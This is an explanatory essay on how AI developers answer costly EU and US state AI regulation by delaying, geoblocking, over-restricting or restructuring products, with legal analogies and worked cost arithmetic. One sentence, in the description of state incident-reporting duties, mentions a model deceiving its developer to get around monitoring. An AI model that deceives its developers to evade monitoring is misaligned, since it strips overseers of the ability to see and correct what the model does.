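# How AI developers respond to costly regulation: withholding products, over-restricting them and restructuring to escape the rules

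## The rules and the choices they leave a developer

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) work under a growing body of law on safety, transparency and personal data. Complying takes money and time and can mean giving up a product or a market, so developers sometimes react in ways that lawmakers did not want. A perverse compliance response is a lawful, or arguably lawful, reaction that defeats the rule's purpose or harms the people it protects. Most of the relevant rules come from the European Union (EU), which has a general data protection law and a separate AI law, and from the American states of California, New York and Illinois, which regulate the developers of the largest AI models. Other laws also affect AI products, including the Digital Markets Act, which sets the EU's competition rules for the biggest platforms.

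### Personal data and the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since May 2018. It contains no rules written for AI models, but it covers almost any handling of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable living person. Text copied from the public web to train a language model will include names, opinions and biographies, so the GDPR applies to collecting that text and training on it, as well as to whatever users later type into the product. It also applies to companies with no office in the EU if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour.

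The GDPR requires a company to have one of six legal bases for each use of personal data. For training on web text, the realistic one is usually "legitimate interests", since a developer cannot get consent from everyone whose posts it collects. To rely on it, the company must have a genuine interest, be unable to reasonably achieve it with less personal data, and not override the interests and rights of the people concerned. Those people may object to the use of their data. The GDPR also forbids processing data on health, religion, politics or sexual orientation unless one of a short list of exceptions applies.

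The company also has procedural duties. It must tell people what it does with their data, collect no more than it needs, and answer requests to see, correct or delete it. Deletion is hard for AI developers because a trained model does not keep its training data in separate records that an engineer can find and remove. If the processing is likely to create a high risk for people, the company must write an impact assessment beforehand. If the assessment shows a high risk that the company cannot reduce, the company must consult the regulator before starting. The regulator has eight weeks to reply and can extend that by six weeks.

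Each EU country has its own data protection authority. A company with a main office in the EU deals mainly with that country's authority, known as its lead authority, while a company with no establishment in the EU can face all of them separately. An authority can order a company to change, suspend or end its processing, or to delete the data. In urgent cases, an authority other than the lead one can impose measures on its own territory for up to three months. Fines reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said in a December 2024 opinion that an authority may order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to erase the dataset or even the model. Such an order could hurt a developer more than a fine if it had just paid for a large training run.

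The United Kingdom kept a close copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The European Commission, which proposes EU law, put forward amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, but these were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's alert *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### The AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. It regulates AI systems, the products people use, mostly by their purpose. It regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and sit inside many products, by their capabilities. A provider develops a system or model and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses a system in its own work.

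The EU bans a short list of AI practices outright, including social scoring and the use of manipulative techniques that cause people significant harm. In 2026 it added systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The new wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers tools built for the purpose and also ordinary image generators, if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has no adequate safeguards against it. A provider can comply by building the safeguards or by switching image generation off.

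High-risk systems are legal but carry heavy duties. They include systems used in hiring, education, policing, migration control and access to essential services, as well as AI safety components in products like medical devices. Providers must run a risk-management process, check the quality of their training data, keep logs and technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and show that the system conforms to the rules before they sell it. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of each system for certain high-risk systems. That is small for a large company, and it excludes the cost of waiting.

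The Act imposes only transparency duties on systems below high risk. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, and makers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Most other systems, such as spam filters, face almost no requirements.

Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which are somewhat lighter for open models. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also test them (including with deliberate attacks), assess and reduce the risks they could create across the EU, report serious incidents and secure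 the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

FLOP stands for floating-point operations, which are single calculations, such as one multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers over and over to improve its predictions, and training compute is the total number of operations this takes. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25, a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10,000 such chips running at full speed would need just under twelve days. Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model, and because more compute has generally meant more capability. People disagree, though, about what the count should include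 and what it misses.

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, another law firm's note, describes the Act as global in application because it binds providers anywhere who place AI on the EU market. The Act also covers foreign providers and deployers whose systems produce output that people use in the EU, so staying out of the EU market largely, but not always completely, frees a company from the Act.

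In July 2026 the EU changed the timetable through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lawmakers explained in its recitals that technical standards had come late, national authorities were not ready, and the compliance burden was heavier than expected. The dates below come from the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the White & Case alert and, for older models, the Act itself.

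| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; most penalties, but not yet fines on providers of those models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including most transparency duties; fines on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new prohibitions; marking of synthetic content by systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
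| 2 August 2027 | Full compliance for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

In December 2026, the developer of a chatbot or a large model is already subject to nearly all the rules in the Act that concern it, while a company selling hiring software has another year. Neither has much official detail to work from. According to the European Parliament briefing, one standard for high-risk systems is finished, on quality management, which came out in October 2026. A company that conforms to such a standard is legally presumed to have met the corresponding duty. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models by then, and pointed providers to a Code of Practice,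 which brings no such presumption.

The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including those by providers of general-purpose models, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information. In each case, the cap is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small ones. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, which may be a larger threat than a fine to a company with a single flagship model.

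### The state laws on frontier models

California was the first state to act. Its governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The three laws' definitions match almost word for word (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

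All three state laws apply to "frontier models", broad general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. DLA Piper (2025), writing about California, notes that this is higher than the EU's threshold, which is 10^25. The 10,000 chips that needed twelve days to reach the EU's threshold would need about 116 days to reach the states'. A model between the two thresholds is presumed to pose systemic risk under EU law, but its developer has no frontier duties in any of the three states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the number of models above 10^26 at a handful in 2026 and cites a projection of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The projection assumes that developers keep adding compute.

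Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an old one. The basic report need only give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. These include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) if it results in death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic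 risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, protect model weights and handle incidents. Their transparency reports must summarise the risk assessments they ran and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, if they describe and justify the redactions.

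The differences are mostly in timing and enforcement.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
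| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the report goes to whichever authority is appropriate. The Illinois clause on transparency reports has no start date of its own, so it presumably takes effect with the act, on 1 January 2027 according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Illinois lets a developer satisfy the whole act by meeting an equivalent federal standard, once the state has designated one. New York allows this only for incident reports.

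The penalty clauses in Illinois, New York and California apply only to large frontier developers (Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* reproduces California's clause). A company with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue must publish a transparency report and report incidents, but these clauses set no fine if it fails to.

The rules apply wherever a developer has its offices. Crowell & Moring read the three state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which includes practically every major frontier developer. The maximum fines differ widely, however. Under the AI Act, a developer with $10 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $700 million for a prohibited practice and $300 million for neglecting its duties on general-purpose models. Under the GDPR, it could be fined up to $400 million. In California the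 maximum is $1 million per violation.

### What a developer can do

A developer that one of these laws covers, or is about to cover, can choose among eight responses, and can combine several of them.

- Comply: meet the rule as its authors intended and carry the cost.
- Delay: launch in the jurisdiction later than elsewhere, which is delayed release.
- Geoblock: refuse the service to users located in the jurisdiction.
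- Remove a feature: offer the product there without the function that brings the duty with it.
- Restrict everyone: drop a function for all users, or shut out a whole class of them, where the rule required only a narrower safeguard (a blanket restriction).
- Restructure: change the model, the company or the contracts so that the rule no longer applies.
- Comply on paper: publish or file what the law requires in a form that informs nobody much.
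- Breach: ignore the rule and risk the penalty.

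## What makes a response to regulation perverse

Of these eight responses, compliance and breach are easy to classify, but the six in between are harder because the same act can be prudent in one case and harmful in another. A company that launches its chatbot late in Europe may be fixing a fault or avoiding paperwork, and the two look alike from outside. A compliance response must pass three tests to count as perverse.

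- Reaction test: the company acts as it does because of the rule, and would otherwise have acted differently.
- Letter test: the conduct keeps to the wording of the law, or a competent lawyer could argue that it does.
- Purpose test: the conduct defeats the purpose of the rule or harms the people the rule protects.

### Applying the tests

The reaction test excludes some cases that look like responses to regulation. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In 68 cases, a release reached the EU or the UK late or not at all. Working from public sources, GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of these mainly to regulation. Nine appear to have had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Those nine fail the reaction test, even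 though European users still got the releases late or not at all.

The letter test is open to dispute because nobody can be sure that a clever scheme is lawful until a court rules on it. McBarnet (2001) makes this point about British and Australian tax schemes in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, and adds that a claim to be within the law often succeeds only because nobody contests it. The same conduct can therefore count as a perverse compliance response today and as a breach after a judgment. Withdrawing a product seldom raises this difficulty, since the AI Act does not oblige a developer to sell anything.

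Laws often have more than one purpose, which makes the purpose test the hardest to apply. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, trace two through the AI Act's history: to promote innovation and the uptake of trustworthy AI, and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. If a developer geoblocks a risky but useful model, people in the EU are protected from its risks but lose its benefits. The test's second half covers rules that achieve their purpose at the expense of the people they protect. For example, a law on health data might lead a chatbot company to refuse all medical questions, which would prevent the misuse of patients' data but leave patients without answers.

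A response is perverse because of its effect on people, whoever is to blame for it. In *A Theory of Loopholes* (2010), the legal scholar Leo Katz argues that a lawyer who exploits a loophole deserves no more criticism than a shrewd parliamentarian who arranges the order of votes to suit his side. He starts from a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which implies that all reasonable voting rules are open to that kind of manipulation, and argues that legal rules are fundamentally similar. With Alvaro Sandroni, he later proved in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind It* (2023) that people can get around any reasonable legal system openly, without lying or breaking the law. If so, a few perverse responses to a law are not evidence that it was badly drafted. McBarnet puts more weight on people's attitude to the law, since a loophole does harm only when someone goes looking for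 it.

### A car that was legally a truck

An old American case in which the facts are known shows how the tests work. Around 2000, US fuel economy rules required a manufacturer's cars to average 27.5 miles per gallon and its light trucks only 20.7. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Light truck* (2007), a vehicle could qualify as a truck if its owner could remove the seats with simple tools to leave a flat floor running to the back. Chrysler built the PT Cruiser, a small retro-styled family car, on the platform of its Dodge Neon. According to CBS News' *Cars, Trucks And Cheating*, a flat rear floor and removable rear seats were enough for regulators to accept it as a truck.

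The Cruiser did about 27 miles per gallon. As a car, it would have pulled Chrysler's car average down slightly. As a truck, it pulled up an average that sport utility vehicles doing 15 miles per gallon were dragging down. An environmental campaigner told CBS News that each Cruiser allowed the company to sell one more "giant gas guzzler". The arithmetic is a little less generous, because the official average is based on fuel used per mile. If *x* is the number of Cruisers needed to offset one 15-mpg vehicle, then

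(*x* + 1) / (*x*/27 + 1/15) = 20.7,

which gives *x* ≈ 1.6. Eight Cruisers made room for about five large SUVs.

The car passes the letter test, because regulators accepted its classification as a truck. The evidence on the reaction test is weaker. Maynard (2000), in *Chrysler plans to get some mileage out of its PT Cruiser*, wrote that the company had many objectives and that meeting the truck criteria was "no doubt" one of them, but this is a motoring journalist's inference. On the purpose test, the damage came from the heavier vehicles that Chrysler could then sell without a fine. An inspector who looked only at the Cruiser would have missed it, because the classification did not make the Cruiser burn more petrol.

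The Environmental Protection Agency, which regulated exhaust emissions, kept treating the Cruiser as a car. The fuel economy regulator closed the loophole in 2006. Mayne (2006) reported in *CAFE Changes Stir Debate* that targets would depend on a vehicle's "footprint", its wheelbase multiplied by its track width, and that a car like the Cruiser would no longer count as a truck by 2011. The US Department of Energy also dates the new classification to model year 2011, by which time Chrysler had stopped making the Cruiser.

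### Avoision and its neighbours

Scholars often describe conduct like Chrysler's as avoision, a blend of "avoidance" and "evasion". The word was in use by the time of Ilersic's *Tax avoision* (1979), a collection of articles from the Institute of Economic Affairs in London. The idea is much older. In *Circumventing the Law*, Stein Hain finds that rabbinic law sorts loopholes into prohibited evasion, permitted avoidance and contested avoision. One of the best-known loopholes is selling leavened food before Passover, during which Jews may not own it.

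Yew and colleagues count conduct as avoision if it complies with the letter of the law, runs contrary to the law's intent in some way, and is economically rational, meaning that it brings the firm a tangible benefit over compliance, such as lower costs. They looked for ways firms could do this under the AI Act, and sort them by whether a firm targets the Act's scope, its exemptions or its categories. They found little documented avoision of the Act in 2025, and drew many of their examples from other fields.

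Perverse compliance response is a wider term. It includes responses that are not economically rational, such as when a company's lawyers misread a rule and the company drops a lawful, profitable feature that its users then lose. It also covers leaving a market entirely. The market-distancing strategies that Yew and colleagues describe let a firm keep some benefit from the EU while moving its AI out of the Act's reach. A developer that gives up its whole European business is not dodging the Act, but it may still leave the people the Act protects worse off.

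Evasion is the easiest related behaviour to distinguish from a perverse response, because it is unlawful. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that reduced their emissions during official tests, so they met the limits only while being tested. The PT Cruiser, by contrast, did have the flat floor that the rule called for.

Creative compliance, McBarnet's term, means packaging an activity so that it falls outside a burdensome rule or inside a favourable one. Her example is British financial firms that paid bonuses in shares because national insurance, a payroll levy, did not apply to shares. When the government extended the levy to any commodity traded on a recognised exchange, firms switched to fine wine. Creative compliance takes deliberate legal work, so over-restricting a product out of nervousness does not count.

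Regulatory arbitrage is close to this. The law professor Victor Fleischer defines it as taking advantage of a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment (abstract reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer*, 2010). The firm changes the legal form but keeps the substance. Splitting a company in two to get under a revenue threshold would qualify, but geoblocking would not, because the developer gives up its business in the blocked region.

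*Perverse Innovation* (Burk, 2015) is about inventions whose main use is to get around a rule. The EU regulates genetically modified crops strictly and had approved only one for planting in the two decades before Burk wrote. Seed producers turned to using radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations in seeds, then bred from the useful ones. These crops escaped the controls, although farmers have had to stop growing some of them because of raised levels of natural toxins. The EU directive expressly exempts this technique, known as mutagenesis, so it is debatable whether the seed producers defeated the law's purpose.

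Burk calls inventive effort perverse because of its aim, and thinks the result can be good. Patent law expects competitors to "invent around" a patent, which may give society a second technology. Courts treat a trivial or already known substitute as an infringement, and Burk suggests that regulators could likewise refuse to reward workarounds that contain nothing new. A developer that escaped a compute threshold by inventing a cheaper and safer way to train would be a perverse innovator in his sense, but would not count as perverse here because it would fail the purpose test.

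Malicious compliance is the everyday name for obeying an order in a way that makes it fail. The nearest legal concept comes from *Compliant Subversion* (Hutt, 2017), which describes attempts to make judicial protections unworkable while complying on the surface. For instance, people facing deportation may follow every procedure but clog the system with frivolous claims. Malice requires intent, which a developer may have if it withholds a product to turn voters against a law, but not if it withholds the product out of fear of a fine. Both responses can pass all three tests.

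Sometimes legislators want a product withdrawn. A company that takes an app for undressing people in photographs off the EU market is responding to the new prohibition in the AI Act as lawmakers hoped. TaxWatch's *What is Tax Avoidance?* makes a comparable point about ISAs, British accounts in which people can invest up to £20,000 a year and pay no tax on the profits. Savers who use ISAs cut their tax bills, but they are not avoiding tax, because Parliament intended them to save tax this way.

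### The argument that withholding shows the law working

Some consumer advocates extend this reasoning from banned apps to ordinary AI products. Sébastien Pant of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, put the case to Kroet (2025), in *No downside for EU consumers from blocking tech giants' AI tools*. If companies cannot guarantee that their AI products respect the law, he said, "then consumers are not missing out", because such products are not yet safe to release in the EU. The argument has four premises, some of which he left unstated:

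1. The law sets the level of safety and respect for rights that consumers are entitled to.
2. If a company cannot guarantee that its product respects the law, the product is below that level.
3. Consumers lose nothing worth having when such a product stays off the market.
4. A company that withholds a product because of regulation does so because it cannot give that guarantee.

It follows that consumers do not miss out, and that the company should change its product while the law stays as it is.

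The argument fits the case of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. X had quietly changed a setting so that it could train on people's posts unless they opted out, and the Irish data protection authority took it to court. X agreed to stop, permanently according to TechRepublic, and Grok became available in the EU without the practice the regulator had objected to.

The second premise is weak because "cannot guarantee" covers both products that break the law and products whose legality nobody can yet establish, and a careful company might withhold either. The third premise also fails if only a document is missing. A provider that has not finished the summary of its training content cannot lawfully put its model on the EU market, but the omission does not make the model dangerous.

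GovAI's figures give the objection some support. The UK and the EU have broadly the same data protection law, yet 11% of the releases came late or not at all in the EU, compared with 7% in the UK. If the companies had withheld only unlawful products, the two figures should be closer. GovAI thinks they differ probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and were slower to clarify how it applies to language models. A defender of BEUC's view could answer that British regulators let unlawful products through, which could also explain the gap.

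Consumer groups also accept that unclear law harms consumers. Euroconsumers, which represents consumers in four EU countries, told Kroet that authorities needed to give companies clear guidance so that Europeans would not be deprived of AI innovation. BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) opposed reopening the AI Act partly because this would expose consumers to more legal uncertainty. How often uncertainty is the real reason for withholding a product remains in dispute. Diego Solier, a Spanish member of the European Parliament, told Kroet that delays of months were a sign that the EU's approach needed "recalibration". Delays alone cannot show this, because they would be expected whether or not uncertainty was the real reason.

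Some facts would help to decide a particular case.

| Fact | Suggests the law is working | Suggests the duty was unclear |
|---|---|---|
| What changed before the launch | The company altered the product or its use of data | The same product launched once a regulator had explained the rule |
| What the regulator had said | It had identified a specific breach | It had left the company's questions unanswered |
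| How the product fared under a similar law elsewhere | A regulator examined it and found a breach | A regulator examined it and found none |

The first row is the most informative, but it can't be applied until the product launches. The evidence for the second is mostly in letters between companies and regulators, which the public seldom sees. A case can also fall on both sides if a regulator clarifies one duty and the company then finds that it has been breaking another.

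### Three hard cases

Suppose a company blocks its new assistant in the EU until an audit is done. If the law requires the audit before launch, the company is complying. For example, the GDPR's compulsory consultation on high-risk processing can take up to fourteen weeks, so a block of that length follows the legal timetable. The block looks perverse if it is in its second year and the company has not hired an auditor. Voluntary audits are harder to judge, because they may be sensible caution or a respectable-sounding excuse for putting a small market last. While the block lasts, outsiders have little evidence of which it is, except whether the company has named an auditor and a date.

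Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the AI Act's threshold. The run costs $20 million less than a bigger one above the threshold, and the developer also avoids the $2 million cost of systemic-risk duties. If the bigger model would have brought in $15 million more, the developer would have trained the smaller one even without the duties, so the choice fails the reaction test. If it would have brought in $21 million more, it would have been $1 million more profitable than the smaller model without the duties but $1 million less profitable with them, so the rule changed the developer's decision. Revenue forecasts for an unbuilt model are far too inaccurate to distinguish these cases, and the developer itself may not know which one it was in.

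Internal records would not settle the question. McBarnet describes how, after British judges struck down a tax scheme partly because it had no business purpose, later schemes included a business purpose and used "careful minuting" to record it. The purpose test can be easier to apply here, because a developer whose smaller model is less capable and less dangerous has not defeated the threshold's purpose, whatever its motive. Yew and colleagues worry about models that stay under the threshold and carry as much risk as those just above it.

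Suppose a law requires chatbots to respond safely when a minor shows signs of self-harm, and a company bans everyone under 18 instead, as some chatbot companies have done. The ban is a reaction to the law and complies with its letter. It also serves the law's purpose if lawmakers wanted minors off these products, but if they wanted products that minors could use safely, the company has avoided the work the law was meant to bring about. A ban that children can get around with a false birth date is worse, because they then use the adult version without the safeguards.

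An effective ban is harder to judge. Some teenagers are better off without the chatbot, while others lose help with schoolwork or the one place they would have mentioned being in trouble. The definition covers harm to the people a rule protects, but it includes no way to weigh one teenager's gain against another's loss. Judging the ban requires estimating how many teenagers are in each group and deciding how much each outcome matters, so two people who agree on every fact could still disagree about whether the ban was perverse.

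## Why a developer withholds, restricts or restructures

A developer that has to respond to a rule needs some way to compare what each response would probably earn. Economists use expected values: they multiply each possible result by its probability and add up the products. For a company that complies and launches, the expected yearly gain in a jurisdiction is

*m* − *c* − *p* × *F*,

where *m* is the product's margin there (what it earns after ordinary costs), *c* is the cost of complying, *p* is the probability that a regulator finds a breach and *F* is the sanction. A company that runs a separate version for the jurisdiction must also subtract the cost of doing so, *d*. Withholding the product earns nothing, so a company that goes by this sum alone launches when the result is above zero.

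Even a company that tries to comply may be found in breach. Its lawyers may misread a vague duty, or the regulator may think its safeguards are too weak.

### A worked example

In this example with invented figures, a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion has an AI feature that would earn €50 million a year in the EU, and complying would cost €20 million a year. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €600 million, and the company assumes any fine would be the maximum.

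| € million a year | 8% chance of a fine | 1% chance of a fine |
|---|---|---|
| Margin in the EU | 50 | 50 |
| Cost of complying | −20 | −20 |
| Expected fine | −48 | −6 |
| Expected gain | −18 | +24 |

The launch breaks even at a legal risk of 5%. The two columns differ only in the company's confidence in its legal position. If compliance were free but the risk stayed at 8%, the launch would gain only €2 million. Cutting the risk to 1% improves the result by €42 million, more than twice the cost of complying. Uncertainty about the law can therefore matter more than the cost of compliance, and a regulator that answers a company's questions may do more to bring about a launch than one that waives half the paperwork.

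Abiri (2025) makes a similar argument against deregulation in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*: clear rules reduce uncertainty, while uncertain liability paralyses companies. A developer can face lawsuits and privacy regulators even where no AI law exists, so *p* does not start at zero. In the example, a new rule that costs €20 million to follow would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a €600 million fine by more than 3.3 percentage points. Real AI rules may not do this, since a vague rule can raise the risk.

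A company earns more by ignoring the rule if doing so raises its chance of a fine by less than the same 3.3 points. Its choice therefore depends heavily on how many violators the authorities catch. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) reports that the Commission expected each member state to need between 1 and 25 extra staff to enforce the AI Act, and that 98% of the major GDPR cases referred to Ireland were unresolved in 2021.

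The example's result depends heavily on the assumption of a maximum fine. Luxembourg's data protection authority fined Amazon €746 million in 2021, which Amazon said it would contest. That was roughly 0.2% of the company's worldwide sales the year before, against a legal maximum of 4%. If the invented company expected a fine of €60 million, it would gain about €25 million by launching even at an 8% risk. When a company quotes the maximum fine to justify withholding a product, the fine it expects is the more useful figure. *F* should also include the cost of any order to withdraw the product.

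Lawmakers tie fines to worldwide turnover so that the largest companies cannot ignore them. As a result, the fine does not depend on what the product earns. A company with the same feature and a turnover of €1 billion would risk a fine of €30 million. With an 8% chance of being fined, its expected loss would be €2.4 million, and it would launch the feature. The larger company would hold the feature back, although it is no more likely to be fined and can better afford the lawyers.

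### When each response pays

Geoblocking makes financial sense when launching would lose money and the company can easily tell where its users are. Siegmann and Anderljung expected geoblocking to be cheap under the AI Act, because a company would probably satisfy the law with a good-faith check such as looking up users' IP addresses, which show roughly where a device is. At an 8% risk, the invented company could spend €1 million a year blocking European users and still be €17 million better off than by launching.

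The company can often do better by removing only the function that triggers the duty. Suppose a reduced version would still earn €35 million in the EU and cost €3 million to maintain. The company would gain €32 million, more than from the full product at a 1% risk. Tesla did something like this in 2019, when it used a software update to limit its Autopilot driver-assistance system in Europe to meet revised rules, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

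A company saves money by restricting a function for everyone when identifying the users a rule protects would cost more than the function earns. Suppose a rule requires a safeguard for a vulnerable group that makes up 4% of users. Identifying them reliably would cost €15 million a year, and the function earns €10 million. Dropping it for everyone is €5 million cheaper, but the other 96% of users lose something the rule never required the company to take away. Heavier fines can make this worse, because a company needs more accurate identification when mistakes cost more. Siegmann and Anderljung make this point about telling EU customers from others, and it also applies to recognising children or people in distress.

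Restructuring pays when a cheap change removes the duty, as a flat floor did for Chrysler. If €2 million of legal and engineering work took the invented feature outside the rule, the company would gain €48 million, twice what it would gain by complying at a 1% risk. The regulator might reject the arrangement and impose the fine, but complying would be the better choice only if the chance of this exceeded 4%. Where a duty starts at a fixed quantity, such as a compute threshold, the threshold is called a notch, and the clustering of firms just below it is called bunching. Yew and colleagues note that the AI Act's heavy fines give firms a reason to prefer such schemes to simply breaking the rules.

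### The Brussels Effect

Sometimes the cheapest course is to follow the EU's rule everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels Effect in a 2012 article and a 2020 book. In her account, it depends on five conditions:

- The EU market is large enough that companies will not abandon it.
- The EU has the expertise and the powers to make its rules stick.
- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
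- The people or things it regulates cannot easily move away, as consumers cannot.
- Companies find it hard or expensive to run one version for the EU and another for the rest of the world.

Siegmann and Anderljung turn these into two decisions. A company first decides whether to stay in the EU, and if it stays, whether to sell the compliant version elsewhere too. On the second decision, it chooses a single version if

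*l* + *v* < *d*,

where *l* is the profit it loses abroad because some customers like the compliant version less, *v* is the extra running cost of compliance abroad, and *d* is again the cost of a separate version. (They also count the paperwork that a company saves by documenting one product for every market.) Suppose, with invented figures again, that a stricter model would lose €5 million abroad and need €4 million worth of additional human oversight there, while training and maintaining a second model would cost €25 million. Selling one model worldwide saves €16 million. If the rule only requires a notice telling users that they are talking to a machine, showing it to Europeans alone costs almost nothing, and a slight dislike of the notice abroad is enough to produce two versions.

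The size of *d* depends on how early in development the two versions have to split, a step Siegmann and Anderljung call forking. A rule about training data forces an early fork, since the company may have to train a second model. An on-screen notice requires only a late fork, as Tesla's update did.

They found Bradford's conditions partly met for AI. They put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more, and multinational companies dominated the industry. The EU's rules were likely to be stricter than American ones, and its consumers were unlikely to move abroad to get better AI products. They were less sure about enforcement, because the draft Act allowed large fines but the authorities might lack the staff to find breaches. They concluded that companies would probably apply EU standards abroad for medical devices and some software that manages workers, but less often for credit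 scoring or government systems, whose markets tend to be national. They expected the Act's bans to have little effect worldwide.

Their analysis covers the Commission's 2021 draft, which set no duties for general-purpose models. They thought that developers might still make large models comply with EU rules worldwide if compliance required changes to the first stage of training. They also foresaw that suppliers might launch later in the EU than elsewhere, and GovAI has since measured such delays.

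The GDPR offers some evidence that the effect is real. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 Princeton thesis which found that 58% of popular websites gave American users the GDPR's rights to delete their data and to take it elsewhere. But extending a deletion form to everyone is cheap, so the result may be weak evidence about rules that affect how a model is trained. Such rules make a second version expensive, which favours worldwide compliance, but they also make the first compliant version expensive, which favours leaving. If the invented company had to spend €100 million a year on a new model to keep a €50 million margin in the EU, it would leave, and users elsewhere would see no change.

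### What the arithmetic leaves out

Withholding a product earns zero only if customers will wait for it. If rivals launch, some customers will leave for good. Suppose this would cost the hypothetical company €30 million in future business. Launching at an 8% risk, with an expected loss of €18 million, is then the better choice. The pressure to launch eases if the main rivals also hold back, which a few large companies can do together more easily than many small ones. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that this helps to explain why Google and Facebook applied an EU code of conduct on online hate speech worldwide.

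Reputation can encourage or discourage compliance. Nestlé drew criticism for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries than in Europe, and technology companies must also consider protests from their own staff. Compliance can raise profit margins, because buyers in Australia and New Zealand treat the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU safety rules, as a sign of quality. Buyers elsewhere may see only a higher price or a missing function.

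A business customer that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model needs a model that allows the tool to meet EU law. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that developers might therefore make their models compliant by default. Refusing could cost a developer far more than the margin on one feature.

Companies may also be more cautious than the formula implies because the managers who decide are risking their own jobs. A manager who approves a launch that ends in a record fine may be fired, but few are likely to be fired because a cautious company missed out on €24 million. However, a developer that hopes to change the rule may benefit from threatening to leave, even if leaving would hurt it.

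A developer's reason may also have nothing to do with the law. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) drew on about 160 sources to sort the reasons organisations abandon AI systems or never build them into six groups: legal and regulatory concerns, ethical concerns, feedback from people affected, technical difficulties, internal politics and a lack of resources. A company could have reasons from several groups but mention only regulation, which puts the blame on somebody else.

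### What complying with the AI Act costs

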